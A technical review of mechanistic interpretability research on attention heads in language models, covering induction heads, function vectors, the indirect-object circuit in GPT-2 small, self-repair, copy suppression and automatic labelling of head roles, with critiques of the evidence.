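Induction heads and the improvement in in-context learning may appear together because they have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models may learn at this point in training to compose layers in general, which would enable induction heads and other mechanisms at the same time. They also had only about 15 snapshots of each large model, so the shared timing is weaker evidence for those models.

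They therefore changed the architecture so that a single layer could do induction. In the modified models, each key is a mixture of the current token's key and the previous token's:

k_j ← σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}

The model learns the number α, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The key at "Quill" already contains some of "Marlow", so an earlier head no longer has to add that information. With this change, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than before. This is good evidence that access to the previous token was what the one-layer models lacked, but it doesn't show that large models use nothing else.

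Induction can also form abruptly when a model has little else to learn. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* trained transformers on sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before. The models first assigned every symbol the same probability, then based their predictions on how often each symbol had occurred in the sequence so far, and then switched rapidly to using how often each symbol had followed the current one. Learning the simpler solution, based on each symbol's overall frequency, appears to have delayed learning the better one.

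### Evidence in small models and large ones

The strongest evidence in the study by Olsson and colleagues comes from more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. In small attention-only models, nearly all the in-context learning came from the induction heads. For most other heads, removing the head appeared to increase in-context learning, probably because of how it was measured. If a model can predict a token either from general knowledge or from the context, damaging its general knowledge leaves more for the context to contribute.

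Ablating every head of a model gets expensive quickly as models grow, and Olsson and colleagues did not do it for their full-scale models. They graded their own evidence accordingly:

| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with feed-forward layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
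| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

They also described individual heads in a model with 13 billion parameters. Some of these heads pass the random-token test but also match text that isn't an exact repeat. One attends from a word in a translated sentence to the word in the original that corresponds to the next word of the translation. Another was tested on lines that each followed one of four templates, such as a month and then an animal, and ended with a colon and the template's number. When the number was missing from the last line, the head put about 65% of its attention from the colon on earlier lines with the same template.

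"Repeats earlier sequences" is therefore too narrow a description of these heads. A broader description, "finds a similar earlier case and continues in the same way", would cover literal copying, translation and template matching. These may all be a single role, but the broader description is vague enough to fit a lot of behaviour after the fact. A few selected heads also cannot show how much of a large model's in-context learning works this way.

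### Heads that carry a task

Researchers more often use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives a few examples of a task and the model performs the task on a new case. After "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a model should answer "late". Exact induction cannot produce this answer, because neither "early" nor "late" has occurred before.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the heads that tell the model which task to perform. They used activation patching, which copies an internal value from one run of a model into another to test what the value causes. First they recorded each head's output at the last token of many prompts for a task and averaged it. Then they ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, such as "hot: short, tall: cold, early:", and replaced one head's output with its average from the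 intact prompts. The head's effect is

P(correct answer, with the replacement) − P(correct answer, without it)

averaged over prompts and tasks. A head with a large effect supplies information about the task that the shuffled examples lack.

In GPT-J, which has 448 heads, they took the ten with the largest effects and added up their average outputs for each task. They call the sum a function vector, and the heads that contribute to it are now called function-vector heads. Adding the vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the layers often made a model perform the task without any examples. The figures below are averages over six tasks, such as giving opposites, capitals or French translations.

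| Model | No examples | No examples, vector added | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These percentages count only questions the model gets right when given ten proper examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. After 'The word "x", means', GPT-J produced the opposite of x 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55.2% with it.

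Adding a function vector near the end of the network had much less effect. Todd and colleagues infer that the vector triggers computations in later layers that produce the answer, rather than containing the answer itself. Like an induction head, then, a function-vector head is not self-contained, because its effect depends on what later layers do with its output.

The method has not worked on every model. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) extracted function vectors from Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models using 16 to 80 heads, but could not get the vectors to make Gemma 3 perform a task without examples. The choice of heads also depends on the selection method. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selected heads by how far their outputs on a task differ from a predicted average. On language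 tasks, only two of its ten heads were among those selected by patching.

### Which heads matter for few-shot learning

At the last token of a few-shot prompt, the function-vector heads in GPT-J attend mainly to the answers in the examples. This resembles induction, but Todd and colleagues found that not all of these heads behave like induction heads on other repeated text. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two types of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

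They scored every head for induction, using its attention on repeated random tokens, and for its function-vector effect, using patching. They took the top 2% on each score, which is about 20 heads in a model with 1,024. In seven of the models the two groups had no heads in common, and in the others they overlapped by 5 to 15%. The scores were still related, since in most models the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads ranked about as high for the function-vector effect.

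Because of this correlation, removing the top induction heads also removes some function-vector heads, which encode the task. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the test without removing any head in the other group's top 2%. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads still reduced it sharply, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two effects were about equal.

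The ranking was reversed on the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In the larger models, removing induction heads affected this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap shrank as models grew. So the disagreement between the two studies is mostly about what "in-context learning" should mean. Induction heads help a model use a long text, but few-shot tasks seem to depend much more on function-vector heads.

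I don't think the comparison is fair, though. Yin and Steinhardt chose function-vector heads for their effect on few-shot answers and induction heads for where they attend in random text, so it is not very surprising that the first group matters more for few-shot answers. They chose the heads on 26 tasks and tested them on 19 others, which rules out heads that only suit particular tasks but does not remove the difference in selection criteria.

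### Heads that change role

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked individual heads across eight training snapshots of seven models from the open Pythia family. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, comparable to those of dedicated induction heads, and these scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. They found no heads that shifted from function-vector to induction.

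A description of a head's role may therefore hold for only part of training. Describing some of these heads as continuing repeated sequences would have predicted their behaviour at step 2,000 but not at the end of training.

Yin and Steinhardt favor the explanation that learning induction first helps a model learn the function-vector mechanism, which is harder to learn but works better for few-shot tasks. This fits the timing, since few-shot accuracy starts to rise when induction heads appear and keeps improving afterward. It does not explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores.

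They also consider the possibility that these heads never switch. A head might instead become polysemantic, adding new behaviours to induction, and its induction score would then fall because its attention serves several purposes. They argue against this by pointing out that removing function-vector heads outside the top 2% for induction still does a lot of damage. But a head outside the top 2% can still rank at the 90th percentile, so some of the heads they removed may perform induction too. How much is unclear, because most heads score low on both measures and even a high rank may mean little induction. As a further test, they propose removing induction heads during training to see how this affects the development of function-vector heads.

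## The 26 heads that complete a name in GPT-2 small

Induction takes two heads in sequence. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced a task that involves many more heads through GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". A simple rule for solving it is to find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

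They built prompts from 15 templates, filled in random names, places and objects, and used both orders of the two names. Their main measure was the logit difference. A logit is the model's raw score for a token before the final softmax, and for this prompt

logit difference = logit("Mary") − logit("John")

Across 100,000 prompts, the logit difference between the right and wrong names averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The logit difference compares only the two names, but other words can also follow "gave a drink to", so the right name's own probability averaged 49%.

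### Patching one head

When activation patching replaces a head's output, as in Todd and colleagues' search for function-vector heads, every later head receives a changed residual stream and may respond to it. The result therefore mixes the head's own contribution with those responses. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to isolate a single route. Take head 9.9, meaning head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero. To find out how much it contributes directly to the prediction:

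1. Run the model on the original prompt and record the output of every head.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to", and record the output of head 9.9 at the last token.
3. Run the original prompt again. Give head 9.9 its output from the corrupted prompt, hold all other heads at their original outputs, and let the feed-forward layers recompute.
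4. Read off the new logit difference.

Suppose the logits of "Mary" and "John" are 15.0 and 11.4 in the original run, and 14.2 and 11.3 after the patch. The logit difference has fallen from 3.6 to 2.9, so the direct route from head 9.9 to the output adds 0.7 to the difference on this prompt. The corrupted prompt has the same grammar as the original, so the patch removes information about the names and leaves the rest of the head's contribution. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

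A path can also end at another head's queries, keys or values. If it ends at the queries, for example, the third step produces new queries, and one more run with those in place shows how much the prediction depends on them. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, looking first for the heads that affect the logits, then for the heads that affect those heads, and so on.

### Seven classes of heads

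The table lists the 26 heads roughly in the order in which information passes between them, using the example about Mary and John.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | Record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
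| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | Attend to "went" and write a similar signal |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | last token | Fetch the signal from the second "John" and turn the name movers away from the first |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | last token | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | last token | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
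| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | last token | Contribute little normally, but replace the name movers if those are missing |

(The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, the person who gives the drink.)

Heads 4.11 and 5.5 are the previous-token head and induction head that *Talking Heads* paired. On ordinary repeated text, an induction head at the second "John" would raise the probability of "went". In this task, the S-inhibition heads use the induction head's output, which indicates that the name is a repeat and where it first occurred. The description "continues repeated sequences" correctly predicts where head 5.5 attends here, but not how the model uses its output.

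The evidence for the name movers is the most direct. On average, they put 0.59 of their attention on the right name. Wang and colleagues also calculated what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest logits in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The name movers' attention depends on earlier heads. When Wang and colleagues patched the routes from the four S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries, attention shifted from "Mary" towards the first "John". An attention map of head 9.9 would show it attending to the right name, but the S-inhibition heads and the nine heads that supply them are what distinguish the names. This is a clear case against the last of the five claims, that heads can be understood one at a time.

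The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one for which name to avoid and one for which position to avoid. To separate them, Wang and colleagues substituted the heads' outputs from prompts with different names or a different name order. The results roughly followed

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

where each signal counts as 1 when it is intact and −1 when it points to the wrong person. The name signal counts as 0 when it belongs to an unrelated name. With both signals reversed, the measured difference was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

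This analysis did not cover the feed-forward layers. The model still did the task well after losing any one of them except the first. Removing all the feed-forward layers after the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the 26 heads cannot complete the name by themselves.

### Before or after "and"

Wang and colleagues did not know what the position signal contained. Adding text at the start of a prompt left the logit difference at 3.57, so the signal was not a simple count from the beginning. They guessed that it encoded the distance between the two occurrences of "John".

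Researchers later examined the signal with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite a model's internal vectors as a few active features. Three features in the attention output of layer 5 mattered most for the task. All three respond to a repeated name but differ in whether the name first appeared before or after the word "and".

To test this without the autoencoders, the researchers replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from other prompts. In one set of prompts, they changed all the names and added filler text at the start and between the two occurrences, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". This preserved about 93% of the logit difference, on a scale where zeroing the outputs preserves none. In another set, they changed only "and" to "alongside", and about 43% remained. The distance between the two occurrences therefore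 matters much less than which side of "and" the repeated name was on, though the remaining 43% suggests that some other cue may also contribute.

The same analysis suggests that the name "S-inhibition" describes only part of what these heads do. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave", the repeated name follows "and", and the signal makes the name movers attend less to the name after "and". In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave", the repeated name comes before "and", and the signal makes head 9.9 attend more to the name after it, so the heads partly promote the right name instead of suppressing the wrong one. Head 5.5 contributes most to the features for both orders, and its attention pattern looks like plain induction in both.

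Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern without autoencoders in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, which traces a separate circuit for each prompt from a single run. GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly into two groups by the order of the names. Head 9.9 appears in both groups but receives very different signals. When the right name comes second, four heads mark it with a feature described as "second item in a parallel pair", and head 8.6 writes the same feature at the last token, which lets head 9.9 match the two. When the right name comes first, the match relies on vaguer cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote and judged these descriptions, which Franco and colleagues call suggestive but not conclusive. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits grouped by the wording of the template instead.

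### Testing the circuit

A circuit (here, a set of heads and the connections between them) can look convincing and still be wrong, so Wang and colleagues tested theirs for faithfulness, completeness and minimality.

A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the whole model. "Interpretability in the Wild" tested this by replacing the outputs of all other heads, and of these 26 at positions where the circuit does not use them, with their averages over corrupted prompts from the same template. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

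A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism. If a model has two identical mechanisms and needs only one, a circuit containing either of them will perform perfectly. The completeness test exposes the omission by removing the same set of heads, K, from the circuit and from the full model:

incompleteness = |F(circuit without K) − F(model without K)|

where F is the average logit difference. The score should be small for every K. There are too many possible sets to try, so Wang and colleagues tried random sets and whole classes, and both gave small scores. They then used a greedy search, which built up the worst sets it could find one head at a time. It found sets with scores of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. One of the sets was 2.2, 5.5, 5.8, 9.6 and 9.9, a mixture of classes with no obvious meaning. Some of what the model does when damaged is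 evidently missing from the circuit.

Minimality means that every head in the circuit contributes something. When all four S-inhibition heads are removed, for example, the circuit's logit difference is 0.24. Restoring head 8.10 raises it to 1.01, while restoring head 7.3 raises it only to 0.43. All 26 heads passed the test, but a small change was enough to pass. For backup heads 9.0 and 11.9, the change was about 0.04, or 1% of the model's logit difference.

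Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit of 13 heads, made up of the name movers, S-inhibition heads, previous-token heads, two induction heads and two duplicate-token heads. This circuit came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the circuit of 26. It was less complete when tested with random sets of heads and whole classes, but both circuits did about equally badly under the greedy search. A high faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that researchers have found the right set of heads.

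Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. They put an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the one in which John gives Mary something, so that each name had already occurred twice. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John. They concede that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit, but the low error rate with the John sentence makes it unlikely that simply adding a sentence caused the errors.

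### Backup heads and self-repair

Ablating all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, even though these heads write the answer. When Wang and colleagues repeated the path patching on the ablated model, other heads had become the main contributors. They selected the eight heads with the largest effects among those not already classified, and called them backup name movers.

"Backup" describes what these heads do in the damaged model, but their behavior in the intact model varies. Four behave much like weaker name movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both. Another mostly copies the first "John", and the last attends to the second "John".

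Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Because of it, a small ablation effect does not prove that a head is idle. Suppose a name mover contributes 2.0 to the logit difference. After its removal, a backup head contributes 1.2 more and a negative head subtracts 0.7 less, so the logit difference falls by only 0.1. Path patching would measure the full 2.0 because it holds the other heads fixed.

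Path patching measures what the head contributes in the intact model, while ablation measures how well the model performs without it. Kadem and Zheng note that a standard set of criteria for faithful explanations assumes that removing one component has the same effect whether or not another is present. Self-repair violates that assumption, so some of the many heads that Michel and colleagues could remove one at a time without harm may have been doing useful work.

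McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, measured which heads do the repairing. They ablated the three name movers and compared each later head's direct contribution to the logit difference before and after. With x_c for a head's contribution before and y_c for its contribution after, its share of the repair is

(y_c − x_c) / Σ_i (y_i − x_i)

where the sum runs over all the later components. The two negative heads accounted for 39%. They normally lower a name that the name movers have raised, so without the name movers they have less to lower.

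The backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers copy it. Without the name movers, they attend to it more and raise its logit. McDougall and colleagues tried to find the signal that controls this. When they removed the signal's component along the direction that represents the right name in the model's output, most backup heads hardly changed. The information must lie in other directions, which they did not identify.

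It is also unclear why models learn to repair themselves. Wang and colleagues suggested dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training and so would favour models with backups. McDougall and colleagues found a weaker form of the negative heads' behaviour in Pythia models trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary for that part of self-repair, but it may still explain the backup heads.

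### Heads that lower the right name

The negative heads 10.7 and 11.10 make GPT-2 small worse at this task. Ablating both raises the circuit's logit difference to 4.07, above that of the full model. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads hedge the model's predictions. Training heavily penalizes confident mistakes, so a head that reduces confidence could help on average.

McDougall and colleagues studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and described a more general role, which they call copy suppression. In "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" because the word has just occurred. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. In the name task, earlier heads also promote copying "Mary", and head 10.7 lowers that name's logit even though "Mary" is the correct answer.

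They checked both of the head's circuits in its weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token makes its own logit one of the ten that fall most. For 95.7%, a query made from the model's prediction of a token matches that token's own key better than any other key.

To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they removed everything else it does. At each position they kept only the output that came from the 5% of context tokens the model was most inclined to predict next, and only the part that lowered the logit of the token in question. They then compared the model's predictions with those of the intact model, using KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are:

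share explained = 1 − (divergence with only copy suppression kept) / (divergence with the head's direct effect ablated)

Copy suppression accounted for 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the output, and for 88.1% on the 1% of predictions where the head mattered most.

This is much better evidence for a stable role than a score on one task, because it covers ordinary text instead of selected sentences. But the test keeps the head's actual attention weights on the surviving tokens, so the strength of the suppression comes from the head itself, and the 76.9% does not mean that the description alone predicts that much of the head's output. McDougall and colleagues say they cannot explain exactly when the head suppresses a token or how strongly.

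Copy suppression also fits the behavior of head 10.7 on repeated random tokens, where it works against induction more strongly than any other head in the model. Removing the head's direct effect changes the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, which is consistent with hedging, although McDougall and colleagues note that this may be a side effect. The label "negative name mover" describes copy suppression in prompts that happen to contain names.

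A negative head can also help on this task. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes one, head 19.1 of the larger GPT-2 Medium, which lowers the score of the repeated name, the wrong answer. The heads that feed its queries are mostly different from those that feed the name movers' queries.

An opposing proposal is to treat positive and negative heads as one unit, since the model uses only their sum. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a two-head example where this is appealing. One head writes predictions that are right in only some cases, and the other cancels them when they are wrong, so neither head gives the answer alone.

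In the name task, the name movers fully control the negative heads, which supports grouping the two together. The grouping fits less well on ordinary text. Head 10.7 responds to a predicted token whichever earlier component predicted it, so its partner changes from one text to the next. A group that included every possible partner would contain much of the model. It seems more useful to describe head 10.7 separately, provided the description covers its input, since the head suppresses what other components are about to copy.

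### How the method changes the answer

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-examined this circuit and others and found that faithfulness scores depend heavily on details of the ablation. Researchers have to decide:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate heads, connections or whole paths
- what values to substitute
- at which tokens to do so
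- whether to destroy information in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to alter the circuit or everything outside it

The seven earlier studies they compared used seven different combinations.

Wang and colleagues described a circuit of specific connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. That test lets two heads in the circuit influence each other through a connection the circuit doesn't include, so ablating individual connections is stricter. The direction of the patch also matters. If researchers run a corrupted prompt and restore the circuit's original outputs, the restored information can also leak through connections outside the circuit. Running the original prompt and corrupting everything outside the circuit prevents this.

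The corrupted prompt determines which information the patch removes. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from prompts that had a different repeated name in the same position. This had less than 8% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads, compared with at least 88% when they altered the position signal instead. The results differ because the duplicate-token and induction heads carry the position of the repeated name and hardly any information about which name it is.

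Averaging has a similar effect. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with three different names, because every original prompt repeats a name and an average over those prompts would preserve that fact. They also tried zero ablation and found the results noisy. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task a circuit has to perform. A faithfulness score of 87% is therefore incomplete without a description of the ablation used to measure it.

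Finally, the result depends on how researchers score the model's answers. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, gave GPT-2 small 300 prompts of the same kind and reported an accuracy of 79.7%. They describe this as within the range that Wang and colleagues reported, but the 99.3% in the original study counts how often the right name outranks the wrong one, while Moghadasi and Ghaderi required the model's first word to be the right name. If the right name is "Mary" and the model gives "the" a probability of 0.4, "Mary" 0.3 and "John" 0.01, the answer fails their test but counts as correct in the original study, with a logit difference of 3.4.

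The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts where one person gives the other "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. The score does not show whether the model chose the wrong name or continued with another word, so it is unclear whether the name circuit itself failed. Accuracy on the 45 prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4% after the removal of a feature labelled as relating to cryptographic keys, which had looked like the cause because it was active on almost all of these failures.

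An average logit difference can hide errors that cancel out. A circuit that scored 1.78 on half of the prompts and 5.34 on the other half would match the model's average of 3.56, even if it didn't match the model's score on any single prompt. This matters here because GPT-2 small uses different signals for the two orders of the names, and the published scores average over both.

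## Sorting the heads of open models by function

Wang and colleagues needed a long series of patching experiments to describe 26 heads of a small model on one kind of sentence. Researchers now use automatic methods to sort hundreds of heads in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models and give them labels such as "retrieval" or "mathematical calculation". If a label is right, removing the labelled heads should damage the named function more than other functions. The label should also still fit the same heads when the prompt changes but the task doesn't. Most of these studies compare the labelled heads with random ones, which shows that the labelled heads matter but not that they perform the named function.

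### Eight cognitive functions

In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) labelled heads with eight functions taken from cognitive science. Four are lower-level (retrieval from the text, knowledge recall, semantic understanding and syntactic understanding) and four are higher-level (mathematical calculation, logical reasoning, inference and decision-making). To collect examples, they had GPT-4o break questions from five reasoning datasets into steps that each needed only one function. Annotators then discarded poor breakdowns and corrected labels. The resulting set, CogQA, has 570 questions and 3,402 steps. One question is about the price of an $80 newspaper subscription after a 45% discount. Finding "$80" and "45%" in the question counts as retrieval, and working out the $36 discount and the $44 price counts as calculation.

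The model under study answered each step, with the earlier steps and their answers in the prompt. Ma and colleagues averaged each head's output over up to five important tokens of the answer. They then trained a small neural network to predict, from the outputs of all the heads together, which of the eight functions the step required. It was right for 75 to 85% of the test steps, depending on the model. The importance of a head for function c is

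importance = average of (∂ŷ_c/∂x) · x

where x is the head's output and ŷ_c is the classifier's score for c. Each function's label went to the heads that ranked above the point where the curve of importance scores flattens out. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, this gave 59 heads for calculation, 118 for retrieval and 142 for logical reasoning.

Ma and colleagues describe the functions as sparse, since each involves only 6 to 14% of this model's heads. But the eight lists add up to 828 labels, so either most heads have a function or many have several. The paper does not report how much the lists overlap.

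The classifier also shows only that a head's output helps to identify the type of step, not that the head performs the corresponding function. A head that marks the current token as a numeral could help the classifier recognise a calculation without doing any arithmetic. Evidence that the heads perform their labelled functions must therefore come from the ablations, in which Ma and colleagues multiplied the outputs of the labelled heads by a factor close to zero.

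Their main score is the percentage of answers that stayed nearly the same as before the ablation, judged by word overlap or similarity of meaning. A low score means that the answers changed, whether the model made a factual mistake or produced nonsense. The most useful results come from masking the heads for one function and testing another:

| Model | Heads masked | Retrieval answers unchanged | Recall answers unchanged |
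|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | random | 84.7% | 83.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | retrieval | 8.2% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | recall | 75.3% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | random | 75.3% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | retrieval | 38.2% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | recall | 71.2% | 30.3% |

In Qwen3-8B, each set of heads mainly affects its own function, as expected from the labels. In Llama, the recall heads have little effect on retrieval, but the retrieval heads disturb recall about as much as the recall heads do. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 99 recall questions, so the gap between 33.3% and 38.4% would be five answers. A second measure of similarity reverses the order of the two sets. "Retrieval" is therefore too narrow a label for what those 118 heads do in Llama.

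The calculation labels did worse on this test. In Llama 3.2 3B, 80.1% of calculation answers stayed the same after masking the calculation heads, compared with 69.7% after masking random ones. But on 100 word problems from GSM8K, masking the calculation heads lowered accuracy from 82% to 38% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 94% to 34% in Qwen3-8B. Ma and colleagues report no results for masking random heads on these problems. The drops may therefore not be specific to calculation heads, since damaging a few heads with no special link to arithmetic can also sharply lower GSM8K scores. In one suggestive example from the paper, a model with its calculation heads masked still set out a sensible method for solving two equations but repeatedly wrote that 4 × 27 is 100.

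They also found that masking retrieval heads reduced accuracy on the later reasoning steps of a question to zero, and took this as a sign of a hierarchy in which reasoning builds on retrieval. But accuracy would also fall to zero if the masked model could no longer produce usable answers of any kind.

### Labels from the words a head writes

Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, label a head by the output words that best account for what it writes. A language model has one direction in the residual stream for each token it can output, and a vector that points along the direction for "July" raises the logit of "July". The method, a version of an algorithm called matching pursuit, looks for a few of these directions that together reproduce a head's output on many texts:

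1. Record the head's output on n texts as the rows of a matrix H.
2. Find the token whose direction has the largest total dot product with the rows, ignoring signs.
3. Fit the rows as closely as possible with the directions chosen so far, and subtract the fit from H.
4. Repeat from step 2 on what remains.

Suppose a head writes (3, 1) on one question and (4, 0) on another, and the directions for "British" and "July" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The outputs total 7 along "British" and 1 along "July", so the method picks "British" first. Subtracting the "British" part leaves (0, 1) and (0, 0). The sum of the squared entries falls from 26 to 1, so "British" accounts for 96% of the output.

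On trivia questions, the first five words for one head of Mistral-7B were "British", "American", "European", "German" and "English". For another head, all five were names of months. For a third, they were "COVID", "Soviet", "Obama", "Biden" and "Clinton". Basile and colleagues label these "Politics", although "recent news and history" would fit about as well.

The method ignores signs, so it cannot distinguish a head that promotes country names from one that suppresses them. For example, head 10.7 in GPT-2 small lowers the logits of words that the model is about to copy, but the method might give it the same label as a head that raises them.

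To find the heads for a chosen topic, Basile and colleagues restrict the list of tokens to words on that topic and rank the heads by how much of their output these words explain. They then reverse the sign of the top heads' outputs, which is a stronger intervention than ablation. If a head adds 2 to the logit of "France", removing the head lowers the logit by 2, while reversing its output lowers the logit by 4.

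For country names, the researchers chose heads using TriviaQA's training questions and tested them on separate questions. Reversing eight heads, 0.8% of the total, noticeably lowered the score on questions whose answer is a country, while the score on other questions fell more gradually. Reversing random heads from the same layers had no significant effect. The researchers also tried a simpler method, selecting the heads that give country names the highest average logit, but reversing those heads lowered both scores equally.

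This supports a label better than a comparison with random heads alone, because it shows that the chosen heads matter more for the named topic than for others. Performance on the other questions still got worse, which Basile and colleagues expected, since a question can involve a country without having one as its answer. The test supports the label only for the eight heads as a group, because one or two of them could account for most of the effect.

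### The same task in a different order

If a head's label describes a stable role, the label should still fit when the order of the prompt changes. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides material for testing this. Its prompts state some facts and ask for the truth value of an expression, as in "A is True, B is False, (¬A or ¬B) is". Each of the 20,000 problems comes in two versions with the same logic and answer, one with the facts first and one with the expression first.

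Chen and colleagues first ablated heads one at a time and kept those whose removal most reduced the model's support for the right answer, including the top heads of every layer. They sorted these heads into three roles. Splitting heads attend to the commas between clauses, transmission heads attend within a clause, and fact-retrieval heads attend to the words "True" and "False" in the facts. The sorting uses a fixed formula for each role. For fact retrieval it is

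score = f − 0.20i − 0.15b + 0.20t − 0.10e + 0.08s

where f, i and b measure attention to the facts, within the clause and to clause boundaries, t is the weight on the head's top token, e is how spread out the attention is, and s is how well two halves of the data agree. Each head gets the role with the highest score.

| Role in Qwen3-8B | Facts first | Expression first |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | 66 | 116 |
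| Transmission | 129 | 114 |
| Fact retrieval | 175 | 167 |
| Total | 370 | 397 |

Chen and colleagues call the roles stable, but they report only these totals, not how many individual heads keep their label. That number could be anywhere from 0 to 347. At most 66 splitting heads, 114 transmission heads and 167 fact-retrieval heads can have the same label in both versions, a total of 347, so at least 23 of the 370 heads labelled with the facts first must change or lose their label. The number could be 0 because Qwen3-8B has 1,152 heads, enough for the two labelled groups to have no heads in common. If the labels in the two versions were unrelated, about 45 heads would match by chance. The published totals are consistent with a count near 300, which would be good evidence of stable roles, and with a count near 45, which would be evidence against them.

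Chen and colleagues also note that all three roles appear in every model and with both prompt orders. The procedure makes this likely whatever the heads do, because it gives every head it keeps exactly one of the three labels, even if the head is polysemantic or fits none of them.

The ablations confirm that the heads matter, at least in the Qwen3 models. In Qwen3-14B, when the facts came first, removing eight transmission heads reduced the gap between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers by 0.34, compared with 0.24 for eight fact-retrieval heads and 0.09 for eight splitting heads. Removing eight random heads slightly increased the gap. But Chen and colleagues drew the random heads from those rejected in the first selection, where removing them had already been shown to do less harm. The comparison therefore supports the selection of heads but not the names given to their roles.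 To support the name "splitting", they would need to show that removing these heads makes the model confuse one clause with the next.

The results were less clear in the other models. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing eight heads lowered accuracy to about the same low level whatever the heads' role, and in Mistral-7B, removing random heads also did severe damage.

### Heads that resemble brain activity

*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka et al., 2026) tested whether the heads that most resemble human brain activity on a task are the ones a model needs for it. People saw seven icons in a pattern such as AAABAAA and chose the eighth, which here is B. The models got the same patterns in words or symbols. The human data are EEG recordings of electrical activity at the scalp, taken from the moment the eye settled on an icon.

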